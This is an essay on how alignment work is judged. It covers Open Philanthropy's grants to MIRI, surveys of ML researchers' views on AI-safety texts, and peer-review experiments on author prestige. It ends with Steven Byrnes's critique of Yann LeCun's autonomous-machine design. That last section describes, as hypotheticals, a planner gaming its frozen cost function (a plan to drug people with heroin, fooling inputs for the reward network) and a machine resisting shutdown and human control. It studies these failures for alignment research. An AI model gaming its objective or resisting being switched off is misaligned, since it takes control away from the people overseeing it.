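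MIRI had also warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence of the work's quality. For example, a funder might initially think a group's research is equally likely to be good or poor, and know that poor research gets lukewarm reviews 90 percent of the time. If good research gets them only 30 percent of the time, lukewarm reviews should lower the funder's confidence that the research is good from 50 to 25 percent. If good research of this unusual kind gets them 80 percent of the time, that confidence should fall only to 47 percent.

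A group doing poor research could give the same warning, and its prediction would also come true. Soares's forecasts show that he understood how outsiders would see MIRI's papers, but they don't show that the outsiders were wrong. Open Philanthropy reported the warning and said it had found no compelling alternative way to measure MIRI's progress.

In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky explained why good work might look unimpressive. He thought progress in AI safety mainly meant getting clearer about the problem. For example, people joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, and somebody then has to realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference completely failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress. He expected the ideas that eventually mattered to have a core about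 three paragraphs long, which most reviewers would believe they could have thought of themselves. He said MIRI's researchers were "flailing around" when their proofs looked hard.

This doesn't help a funder, even if it accurately describes how the field will advance, because a shallow idea also looks like something anyone could have thought of. At least one adviser did look for the kind of value Yudkowsky described. This adviser wrote that *Inductive Coherence* would have to be valuable for its conceptual insight, and was not optimistic about finding any.

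### Which papers, and what kind of student

MIRI (2016) acknowledged in its grant announcement that the reviews were "generally negative". It added that the two papers reviewers had criticised most led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more significant. It said that perhaps it had explained the two papers badly, or perhaps nobody could easily see their importance from the papers alone.

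Gregory, a commenter on MIRI's fundraising post, was less forgiving. He had been disappointed by MIRI's lack of tangible results for more than four years. He called the comparison with a graduate student harsh, given how the papers had been selected, but he couldn't understand the selection. Since people already doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, he would have sent the papers that academics were most likely to admire.

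MIRI submitted *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* to Open Philanthropy. A leading AI conference had already accepted the paper, and Soares gave it at least a 40 percent chance of a good reception. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet their other criteria. They had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to learn what an additional researcher might contribute, and they wanted to avoid older work on which Christiano might have collaborated.

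Soares also regarded *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delayed answers as one result. Each gave a simple way to get one desirable property, and the interesting discovery was that the two methods didn't fit together. He said Garrabrant's achievement was noticing this, and that the proof in the paper on delayed answers had taken less than a week. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers would have missed the conflict between the methods. Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication and took some of the blame.

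The comparison with a student was therefore a poor measure of MIRI as an organisation, and Open Philanthropy applied it only to the work under review. It also measured difficulty more than importance. On its review form, Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results, and suggested they answer in terms of what a graduate student could do in a month. This is a reasonable way to judge skill, but it can undervalue a crucial idea that is easy to prove once someone has thought of it.

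However, a better selection would not have removed the doubts about relevance, and Dewey's doubts are the hardest for MIRI to explain away. He had worked with MIRI before and had a background in alignment research, yet he remained unpersuaded after 100 hours. Soares blamed himself for much of this, because he had answered Dewey's questions about which disasters each piece of research would prevent instead of saying that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research that way. A summary Dewey wrote midway showed that he had misunderstood many of Soares's ideas. Gregory thought it more likely that the research wasn't very good, and said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

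The argument may have influenced other donors. A few days before its fundraiser ended, MIRI had received roughly 35 to 60 percent of what Soares would have expected based on past years. Gregory suspected that Open Philanthropy's review was partly responsible. Soares thought the grant might have put some donors off by leading them to expect Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding. Neither had evidence from the donors. Later donations made up the shortfall against MIRI's $750,000 target.

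### Logical induction

MIRI released its paper on logical induction soon after the first grant. The method assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as a price in an imaginary betting market, where a share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true. The prices count as good if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

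Suppose the market charges 12 cents for a share in each of the ten possible values of a certain digit of pi. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out exactly a dollar, for a certain profit of 20 cents. If the market repeated this mistake digit after digit, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so in the long run the ten prices have to add up to about a dollar. If the market kept charging 30 cents for the claim that a digit is 7, a trader could sell that share every time and gain 20 cents on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The rule against unlimited profits therefore makes the probabilities both consistent with logic and responsive to patterns, which MIRI's earlier papers had achieved only separately.

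This result is much more elegant than those in either of those papers. But it is still a guarantee about the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The adviser who wanted to know how a real system would behave when it had to stop computing and act could make the same objection.

### The second grant

In 2016, Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. In 2017, sooner than expected, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

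The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said that they were interested in AI safety, that at least one of its close advisers rated them as outstanding, and that they were "generally regarded as outstanding by the ML community". It had previously found nobody with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

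Two of those three qualifications describe the reviewer's standing, and the announcement gives none of the reviewer's arguments. It is still reasonable to give weight to an expert's opinion about work you can't evaluate yourself. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it struggled to find people who could judge MIRI's work, and by 2017 it had one such reviewer.

The authors' standing had not changed between the two verdicts, but they benefited from the reviewer's. This is one way for people without academic standing to get a hearing, though it requires someone eminent who is willing to read their work first.

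It's harder to say how much the result itself contributed. Dewey and Christiano had already reviewed logical induction before the first grant, so Open Philanthropy knew about it when it settled on $500,000. But it had said it would remain uncertain about the result until MIRI wrote it up. By 2017 an outside expert could examine a finished paper, and a weaker paper might not have won such a review from anyone.

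A single enthusiastic review may also deserve less weight because the more people a funder asks, the more likely it is that one of them will love the work. Open Philanthropy had failed to find such a reviewer before, and it didn't say how many people it had consulted. If ten outstanding researchers each had a 10 percent chance of loving a competent but unimportant paper, the chance that at least one of them would love it would be 65 percent.

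Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-qualified enthusiast among many sceptics can support that claim, but not the claim that the research will probably succeed. Open Philanthropy also said that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a lab based on one such review. It was also relying on its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI, including MIRI's history of work on the problem and its distinctive point of view.

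The other stated reason for the increase was unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had made few grants in AI safety, and it worried that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made several more, so a large grant to MIRI would stand out less. It didn't say how much of the increase was due to this. But $1.25 million a year was within the range it had considered defensible in 2016, so a fairly small change of mind could have led to a much larger grant.

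The second grant also settled a bet. Gregory had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. Gregory took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. His new opinion depended on Open Philanthropy's, which depended largely on one anonymous researcher's. Someone counting MIRI's supporters in 2017 could have listed an eminent scientist, a major funder and a former critic without noticing that much of their support came from the same review.

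## Which safety texts machine-learning researchers preferred, and whether the author's name mattered

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's manner had made machine-learning researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, but it cited no survey of them. Six years later, Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave about 28 machine-learning researchers eight introductions to AI safety and asked for their opinions. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes this as a small pilot study. Gates and Burns had picked the participants at random from researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences.

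### Eight introductions to AI safety

Every participant got all eight texts, some of which were recorded talks with transcripts. The suggested times added up to three and a half hours. Participants rated each text from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

The authors' standing with this audience varied widely. Stuart Russell co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman did machine-learning research at universities, and John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI. Paul Christiano was also a machine-learning researcher but was better known for his alignment work. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher, Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, and Gates was not an AI researcher.

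The table lists the texts in the order in which people read them, with their ranks on each question. A range means a tie.

| Author | Text | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Bowman | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Steinhardt | *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
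| Carlsmith | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |
| Cotra | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Schulman | *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |

On the three questions combined, Steinhardt ranked first, Gates and Bowman next, and then Schulman and Russell. Participants tended not to like Cotra's essay, and they liked Carlsmith's talk even less. Gates noted that effective altruists seemed fond of Christiano's, Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces, and that Gates and Burns also thought them great. So people who chose readings for machine-learning researchers by their own taste could easily have picked the ones the researchers liked least.

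Texts next to each other in the ranking had similar scores. Steinhardt's text averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* calculated that if people liked the two equally, a gap at least this big would appear about 29 percent of the time. The calculation treated the ratings as if different people had given them. A better test would compare each person's two ratings, but Gates published summary statistics without a formal test.

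In written answers, participants repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation.

### Why the ranking can't isolate the author's name

The request to hear from AI researchers is direct evidence that the messenger mattered to some participants. But the texts also differed in tone and subject. One commenter under Gates's post pointed out that Steinhardt's series says little about the risks of AI until the last of its four posts, and thought an article that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won. The dislike of existential risk in the written answers also suggests that content affected the ratings, because people who object to a conclusion tend to give lower marks to texts that argue for it, whoever wrote them.

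That isn't the whole explanation either, since Gates's talk dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still came second. It may have done well because it reported what machine-learning researchers thought about these arguments, and so could answer objections the audience was likely to have. Participants may also have favored it because they knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, although Gates said they seemed happy to be critical.

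The fixed reading order is another problem. Everyone read Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk before Christiano's survey of research that might prevent it. Someone who found Carlsmith far-fetched may have been less patient with Cotra and Christiano afterwards.

The author's standing in the field did not decide the ratings. Russell placed only in the middle of the table and Christiano near the bottom, while Gates did better than standing alone would predict. Despite the complaint about philosophy, these readers liked Steinhardt's series best, in which he argues that machine-learning researchers underrate philosophical approaches and defends thought experiments in one post. Readers may accept philosophy more easily from a colleague who starts with examples from machine learning. With only one text per author, we can't tell whether it mattered more that the writer was a colleague or that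 he used those examples.

A commenter proposed keeping the texts but swapping the names, so that a high-status machine-learning researcher appeared as the author of Cotra's essay. The commenter suspected that readers call a claim deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. Gates agreed that status and perceived expertise seemed important, but expected to lack the money, time and access to researchers needed for the test. Gates was still willing to treat the importance of status as fairly well established, based on these results, similar reports from others and many anecdotes. That seems too confident, because the study did not vary status independently of other factors.

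### Conversations and a survey

One of those reports was by Marius Hobbhahn, who described talking about AI safety with more than 100 academics. He reported that technical discussion interested them more than alarm did, which fits the written complaints in Gates and Burns's study. But Hobbhahn held all of these conversations himself, so his account can't show whether the same academics would have listened more closely to someone eminent.

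Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the standard arguments as questions, asking, for example, what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Five or six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

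There was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be slight. Still, the result suggests that someone who isn't an AI researcher can get AI researchers to listen seriously, at least by asking for their opinions and addressing their objections one at a time. Gates did not ask them to accept a solution, which might have been harder.

Of 55 interviewed researchers who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 wanted to learn more first, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. On Arbital, Yudkowsky had advised newcomers to pick a subproblem, but some of these established researchers wanted the field to give them one.

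Severin Field later surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

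Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the differences were not statistically significant, and none of the passages changed people's opinions much. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. Russell's essay had ranked in the middle in Gates and Burns's study, where it was compared with different texts. Field suggested that passages backed by experts did slightly better than alarming ones. But Russell's passage differed from Aschenbrenner's in both the author's name and the tone, so the same confound applies here.

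The survey is more informative about vocabulary. Worries about power-seeking AI rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same resources help with almost any goal. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract says only 21 percent had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21 percent is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Among academics, 70 percent had little or no familiarity with it. If readers on alignment forums screen proposals by whether the author uses the right terms, they will screen out most academic machine-learning researchers along with the cranks. Machine-learning researchers could likewise screen out safety researchers, because those in the sample were less familiar with some machine-learning terms, such as Markov random fields.

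Field thought much scepticism about AI risk might come from unfamiliarity with the literature, but the evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to learn the terms. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

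### One finance paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, kept a text the same and changed its named author, which none of the studies above did. They used a finance paper written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, and his work had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so the experiment could vary the author without varying the institution. The researchers kept the paper offline until the experiment ended, to stop reviewers from looking it up.

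The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each researcher saw either Smith or Inoua listed as corresponding author, or saw no name. Those who agreed to review learned that their report would be part of a scientific study, but not what the study was testing.

The cleanest comparison is among reviewers whose invitations named no author. They all agreed to review before some of them saw a name on the manuscript, so the name could not have influenced who took part.

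| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the paper's odds of avoiding a "reject", and Inoua's name halved them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

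Reviewers also answered six questions about the manuscript, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. They rated the same manuscript higher on all six when they saw Smith's name. Huber and colleagues compared this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves judgments of everything else about them. The experiment did not detect a smaller effect among reviewers with more citations.

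When the invitation named Smith, 38.5 percent of those who replied agreed to review, compared with 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable. A famous name therefore made people more likely to agree to review, while an unknown name had little or no negative effect at the invitation stage.

People who agreed to review the paper knowing it was Inoua's also reviewed it more favorably than those who learned his name only after agreeing. The paper still seemed to get a worse reception from them than it did without a name, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An obscure author may get a better reception from a few readers who chose to read the work than from a representative sample.

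The experiment used only one paper, with an extreme contrast in prominence between its authors. Reviewers can also infer other things from an unfamiliar name, such as nationality, and the experiment could not separate their effects from that of obscurity. The size of the effect may therefore be unusual.

### Smaller and less consistent effects

Two organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, ran a broader experiment while deciding whether to hide authors' names in future. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*) randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names. They planned for two reviewers from each group to assess each of the 500 papers.

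An author counted as famous with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications in all, a much lower bar than a Nobel prize. Reviewers who could see the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a famous author's paper, compared with reviewers who couldn't. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook). If a paper had a 30 percent chance of a favourable score from a reviewer who couldn't see the names, its chance would rise to about 41 percent when the reviewer could see a famous author's name, and to about 47 percent when the reviewer could see a top company's name.

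Seeing the authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before the organisers assigned the papers, reviewers bid for those that interested them. Reviewers who could see names bid for about 20 papers on average, compared with 25 for those who could not, and they leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. They showed no clear preference for famous authors at this stage.

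The bidding makes the scores harder to interpret. A reviewer who could see the author's name might bid for a paper because they already knew and liked the author's work, while one who couldn't might bid because of the title. So although reviewers were randomly assigned to the two groups, they weren't randomly assigned to papers. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and colleagues thought the design could have hidden part of the effect, because even reviewers with access to the names received manuscripts without them.

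Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals, with invented authors from invented institutions. The journals detected three and rejected eight of the nine that went through review, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any under the original names, and the journals might have rejected some of those too. When NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38 to 64 percent of the papers the first one chose.

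The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* either to reviewers who could see the author's name or to reviewers who could not. Authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers could see their names, but seeing the name made no significant difference for authors from institutions at the top or bottom. If reviewers simply rewarded prestige, authors from the top institutions should have gained the most.

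More recent work doesn't settle the size of the effect:

- A three-year randomised trial by the British Ecological Society found less bias when reviewers couldn't see authors' identities, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial*.
- *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* of abstracts covers several disciplines, and the title gives the result.
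- The researchers behind Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) found that hiding names reduced prestige bias less than they had hoped, and that reviewers then disagreed more.

*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled experiments on this question are scarce, often cover a single journal or conference, and can reach incompatible conclusions. There is some evidence from the population that Gates and Burns sampled. An observational study cited in *The role of author identities in peer review* found that reviewing at ICLR favoured authors from top-ranked institutions, though observational data can't fully separate the effect of a paper's quality from that of its author's institution.

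### What a name tells a reviewer

It may be reasonable for a reviewer to trust a Nobel laureate more than a novice. Nobody checks every step of a paper, and an author with a long record of careful work is probably less likely to have made a mistake in the unchecked steps. But an editor asks for a review to learn something the author's record doesn't already show. If the reviewer's enthusiasm comes partly from the author's fame, and the editor also gives weight to that fame, the author's record is counted twice.

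*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* tested whether seeing authors' names helps reviewers pick good work, using 530 conference submissions that were each reviewed both with and without the names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. The two kinds of review predicted eventual publication about equally well, and neither predicted the quality of the accepted talks. The researchers concluded that showing names did not improve the reviews enough to justify the risk of favouring particular people or groups.

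The talks are weak evidence because all of them had already passed review, and it's hard to predict differences within a group selected for being good. The result on publication is more useful, although publication is an imperfect measure of quality. If the journals that later published the work also favoured senior authors, reviewers who could see names should have looked more accurate, but they had no clear advantage.

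Information Matters reports greater disagreement when names are hidden, but this may not be a reason to show them. Names could create agreement without making anyone more accurate, as Tomkins and colleagues noted in describing a standard argument. Two reviewers who both favour famous authors will tend to give similar scores even if neither has understood the paper. Similarly, agreement among three readers who use the same credentials to screen proposals is weaker evidence than it looks.

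### From finance papers to alignment proposals

These experiments make it likely that an author's name also affects how people judge alignment proposals, but they don't show by how much. It is reasonable to guess that the effect is larger than in the finance experiment, though nobody has tested this. The finance reviewers had data, an established method and a complete manuscript, and Smith's name still changed their answers. Readers of an alignment proposal often have less to check, so they may rely more on the author.

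The effect could also be reversed for some readers. Smith was famous among the people who reviewed his paper, but on LessWrong a celebrated professor's name might impress readers less than Yudkowsky's. The commenter who suggested swapping the authors was talking about conference attendees, who may not rank researchers the way other readers do.

Finance reviewers wrote private, anonymous reports for a journal, so they could gain nothing from Smith by flattering him. Forum comments are public and usually appear under a lasting username, so some people may go easy on a well-known researcher they hope to work with, while others may enjoy refuting one in front of an audience. Readers can also see one another's votes and comments, which could magnify a small initial advantage.

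The finding on willingness to review applies even less to alignment proposals. Inoua's name hardly reduced the number of people who agreed to review his paper, but their invitation came from a journal editor, someone with standing who had already decided that the paper deserved a review. An outsider who posts a proposal online has no such editor and will most likely get no response.

The proposals most in need of explanation also differ greatly from the finance paper, which about half of the reviewers would have let through with no author named. A famous name can help a borderline paper most. If Smith's name always tripled the odds that a reader would take a proposal seriously, it would raise the share of readers who did so from 50 percent to about 75 percent, but from 1 percent to only about 3 percent. In practice, a name might help a hopeless proposal more than this, for example by getting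 people to supply its missing steps. None of these experiments tested a claim to have solved an entire field's central problem.

A test with about 20 readers for each author name would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the difference between Smith and Inoua in the finance experiment. If the effect were closer to the one for famous authors at WSDM, the test would need roughly 270 readers for each name, far more than Gates and Burns had.

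Swapping the names on existing essays would mean lying to participants, which Tomkins and colleagues refused to do. Huber and colleagues avoided this by using a paper with one famous and one obscure author and showing only one name at a time. A well-known alignment researcher and an unknown one could write a proposal together for the same kind of test. They could include a flaw that a careful reader can find, such as a design for an enchanted broom that lets the wire to its off switch break. If fewer people found the flaw when shown the famous name, that would show standing had affected how carefully they checked the argument.

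## Yann LeCun's claim that his architecture would be controllable

Yann LeCun has about as much academic standing as anyone in AI. He helped develop deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The award is the highest distinction in computer science, and a video script by jai on the Effective Altruism Forum compares it to a Nobel Prize. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta.

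*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a machine that would learn more like an animal or a person, and would reason and plan. LeCun called the work a position paper, said that almost all of its ideas came from other people, and posted it on a site where readers could comment. He presented the design as a path to AI that people could control. If that were true, the design would come close to solving the alignment problem, though he didn't call it a solution.

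### How the machine would choose its actions

The central part is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next given the current state of the world and a possible action. A planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, a cost module gives each state a number, and the planner adjusts the sequence to minimize the total. The machine then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

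LeCun describes the cost as the machine's level of discomfort. For a state *s*, it has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers write in advance and learning cannot change. It is a weighted sum of separate drives, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. TC is the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. The machine stores states it has seen or imagined, along with their intrinsic costs. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for an earlier state and the intrinsic cost that came later. For example, a battery at 5 percent may do a robot no harm now, but the critic can learn that a higher intrinsic cost usually follows. The planner can use the critic's estimate instead of simulating every plan to the end.

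Another module, the configurator, sets the weights on the drives to suit the task.

### What LeCun claimed for the design

LeCun preferred to give a machine an objective rather than program each behaviour. He thought an objective was much easier to engineer, and more robust, because the machine could find a new way to meet it when circumstances changed. In his design, the intrinsic cost had to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

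LeCun's suggested drives included pain, hunger and curiosity. He also suggested social drives, such as finding people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant, which he compared to empathy in animals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour would cause the machine discomfort.

The paper contains little else about safety. LeCun gave specifics about the intrinsic cost in only a few paragraphs out of more than 45 pages of text, over half of which concerns the world model. He admitted that he did not know whether the world model could learn from video, and he called the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal. But his list of open questions does not include how to write an intrinsic cost that would make the machine kind or obedient.

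LeCun was much more confident in public. He told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry* (2023). On Twitter he argued that AI systems would dominate people only if they were specifically designed to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so".

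Making the intrinsic cost immutable would stop the machine from unlearning good drives, but it would also preserve bad ones. It wouldn't keep the machine's behaviour constant, because the configurator can change the weight given to each drive. If the configurator sets the weight on empathy to zero, the code for empathy remains unchanged but has no effect.

### Why everything depends on the intrinsic cost

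Steven Byrnes, one of the researchers Shimi had praised, replied in May 2023 with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works full-time on aligning AI of roughly this kind, and he agreed with many of LeCun's assumptions about how it would work.

In LeCun's design, the world model only predicts and the planner only looks for plans with a low cost. If the machine is to treat people well for its own reasons, those reasons have to come from the intrinsic cost. A better world model would make the machine better at achieving a low cost, whatever that cost rewarded, but it would not supply those reasons.

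Byrnes then pointed out that three of the drives LeCun proposed work against human control. A robot that avoids hunger has a reason to secure its own electricity in case people decide not to recharge it. One that avoids pain has a reason to get out of reach of anyone who might hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to stop depending on people for interesting things to do. These are all cases of instrumental convergence.

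Removing the three drives would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and an ordinary goal like designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to want resources and to avoid being switched off. Treating the machine well would not be enough either. Byrnes observed that sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and that kindness towards them doesn't reliably make them kind in return.

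So the design needs drives that make the machine care about people, and Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write them. He thought it was probably possible, since most human brains have such drives. In the comments he guessed that the human version would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand.

### A cost function that recommends heroin

LeCun did not explain how a machine would measure joy or praise, so Byrnes had to invent a method before he could criticise the proposal. In his version, engineers would collect video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful and whether one is in pain. They would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

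The numbers below are invented, except those in Byrnes's heroin plan. Each rating goes up to 10, and the cost is the pain rating minus the other four ratings.

| Plan | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and clean for a family | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −19 |
| Strap people to beds and give them heroin until they thank the robot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −40 |
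| Implant electrodes that keep people blissful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | −39 |

The planner picks the plan with the lowest cost, which is the heroin plan. If the engineers add 30 points to the cost of any plan that involves drugging people, the heroin plan's cost rises to −10. Housework now has a lower cost than heroin, but the electrode plan has the lowest of the three. This is the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem from Arbital's index.

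Byrnes thought some failure of this general kind was likely and saw no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he did not say that a real machine would necessarily fail in this particular way. He would presumably enjoy heroin but isn't trying to get it, and a machine's choices would also depend on what its critic had learned.

One reader objected that the people in the example seem to approve of their new lives, so calling the outcome bad requires a controversial moral view. Whether the outcome is bad is a real ethical question, but LeCun's claim fails either way, because he said the machine would be controllable and the people strapped to beds are not controlling it.

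### Where the critic and the cost come apart

The table assumes that the machine rates every plan correctly. Byrnes described two ways the ratings could go wrong even if the engineers chose better questions.

The frozen network might not measure what the people labelling the video intended. A robot might find that films of happy people lower its cost and start making its own. It might then discover that certain odd textures on the screen lower the cost further, even if nobody in the film is happy. Those textures would be adversarial examples, inputs that fool a neural network, in this case one inside the robot. If people tried to switch off the film, the robot would have a reason to stop them.

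The critic might also fail to predict the intrinsic cost. It learns from the machine's past, but a machine that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its past. A stronger planner makes the same critic more dangerous because it considers more of these plans. Suppose 1 unfamiliar plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the critic rates as excellent. A planner that considers 10 such plans has a 0.1 percent chance of coming across one of these errors. A planner that considers 100,000 almost certainly will, and it will choose the disastrous plan because of the high rating.

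LeCun's design may make this worse. He wanted every module to be differentiable, which lets the planner calculate how small changes to its actions would affect the cost, then adjust those actions in the direction that lowers it fastest. Researchers often construct adversarial examples the same way.

A natural remedy is to penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes saw some promise in the idea, but he thought the obvious versions would stop the machine from learning or inventing anything new, and he didn't know how to make it work.

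### Replies and attempted repairs

One commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's paper receives the machine's internal description of the world, not the raw video Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes accepted that this might help the frozen network cope with new situations, but he thought it would make labelling harder, because people would have to judge internal descriptions they can't read. He also noticed a conflict in the design, because the world model's descriptions keep changing as it learns, while the module that has to interpret them must never change.

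Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, suggested training a network on huge amounts of video and text to predict how a person would feel in any situation. Byrnes replied that this was standard preparation for the labelling step he had already described, and not the hard part. Someone else pointed out that GPT-4 already showed some ability to reason about morality. That objection is stronger than it may have looked in 2023, because language models have improved a lot and an engineer could now have one rate the planner's predictions. It would probably not approve the heroin. But the planner would still search for the plan that a neural network scored highest, so a powerful enough search could find plans that the language model wrongly approved.

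Roman Leventov, who had commented on Byrnes's drafts, proposed the most developed repair in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is LeCun's technical term for the world model. Leventov's "Altruism Controller" would record how much of a plan's appeal usually came from social drives and how much from things like power and resources. Practical considerations would normally dominate small movements, such as opening a kitchen cabinet, but making people happy should matter more in a plan covering a whole day. If selfish drives had an unusually large influence on a plan, or the situation was completely new, the controller would make the machine reconsider.

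This could catch a robot that was hoarding electricity. It is less clear that it would catch the heroin plan, which appeals entirely to the social drives. The controller might detect that the situation was new, but the machine would then have to use the same cost function to find a better plan.

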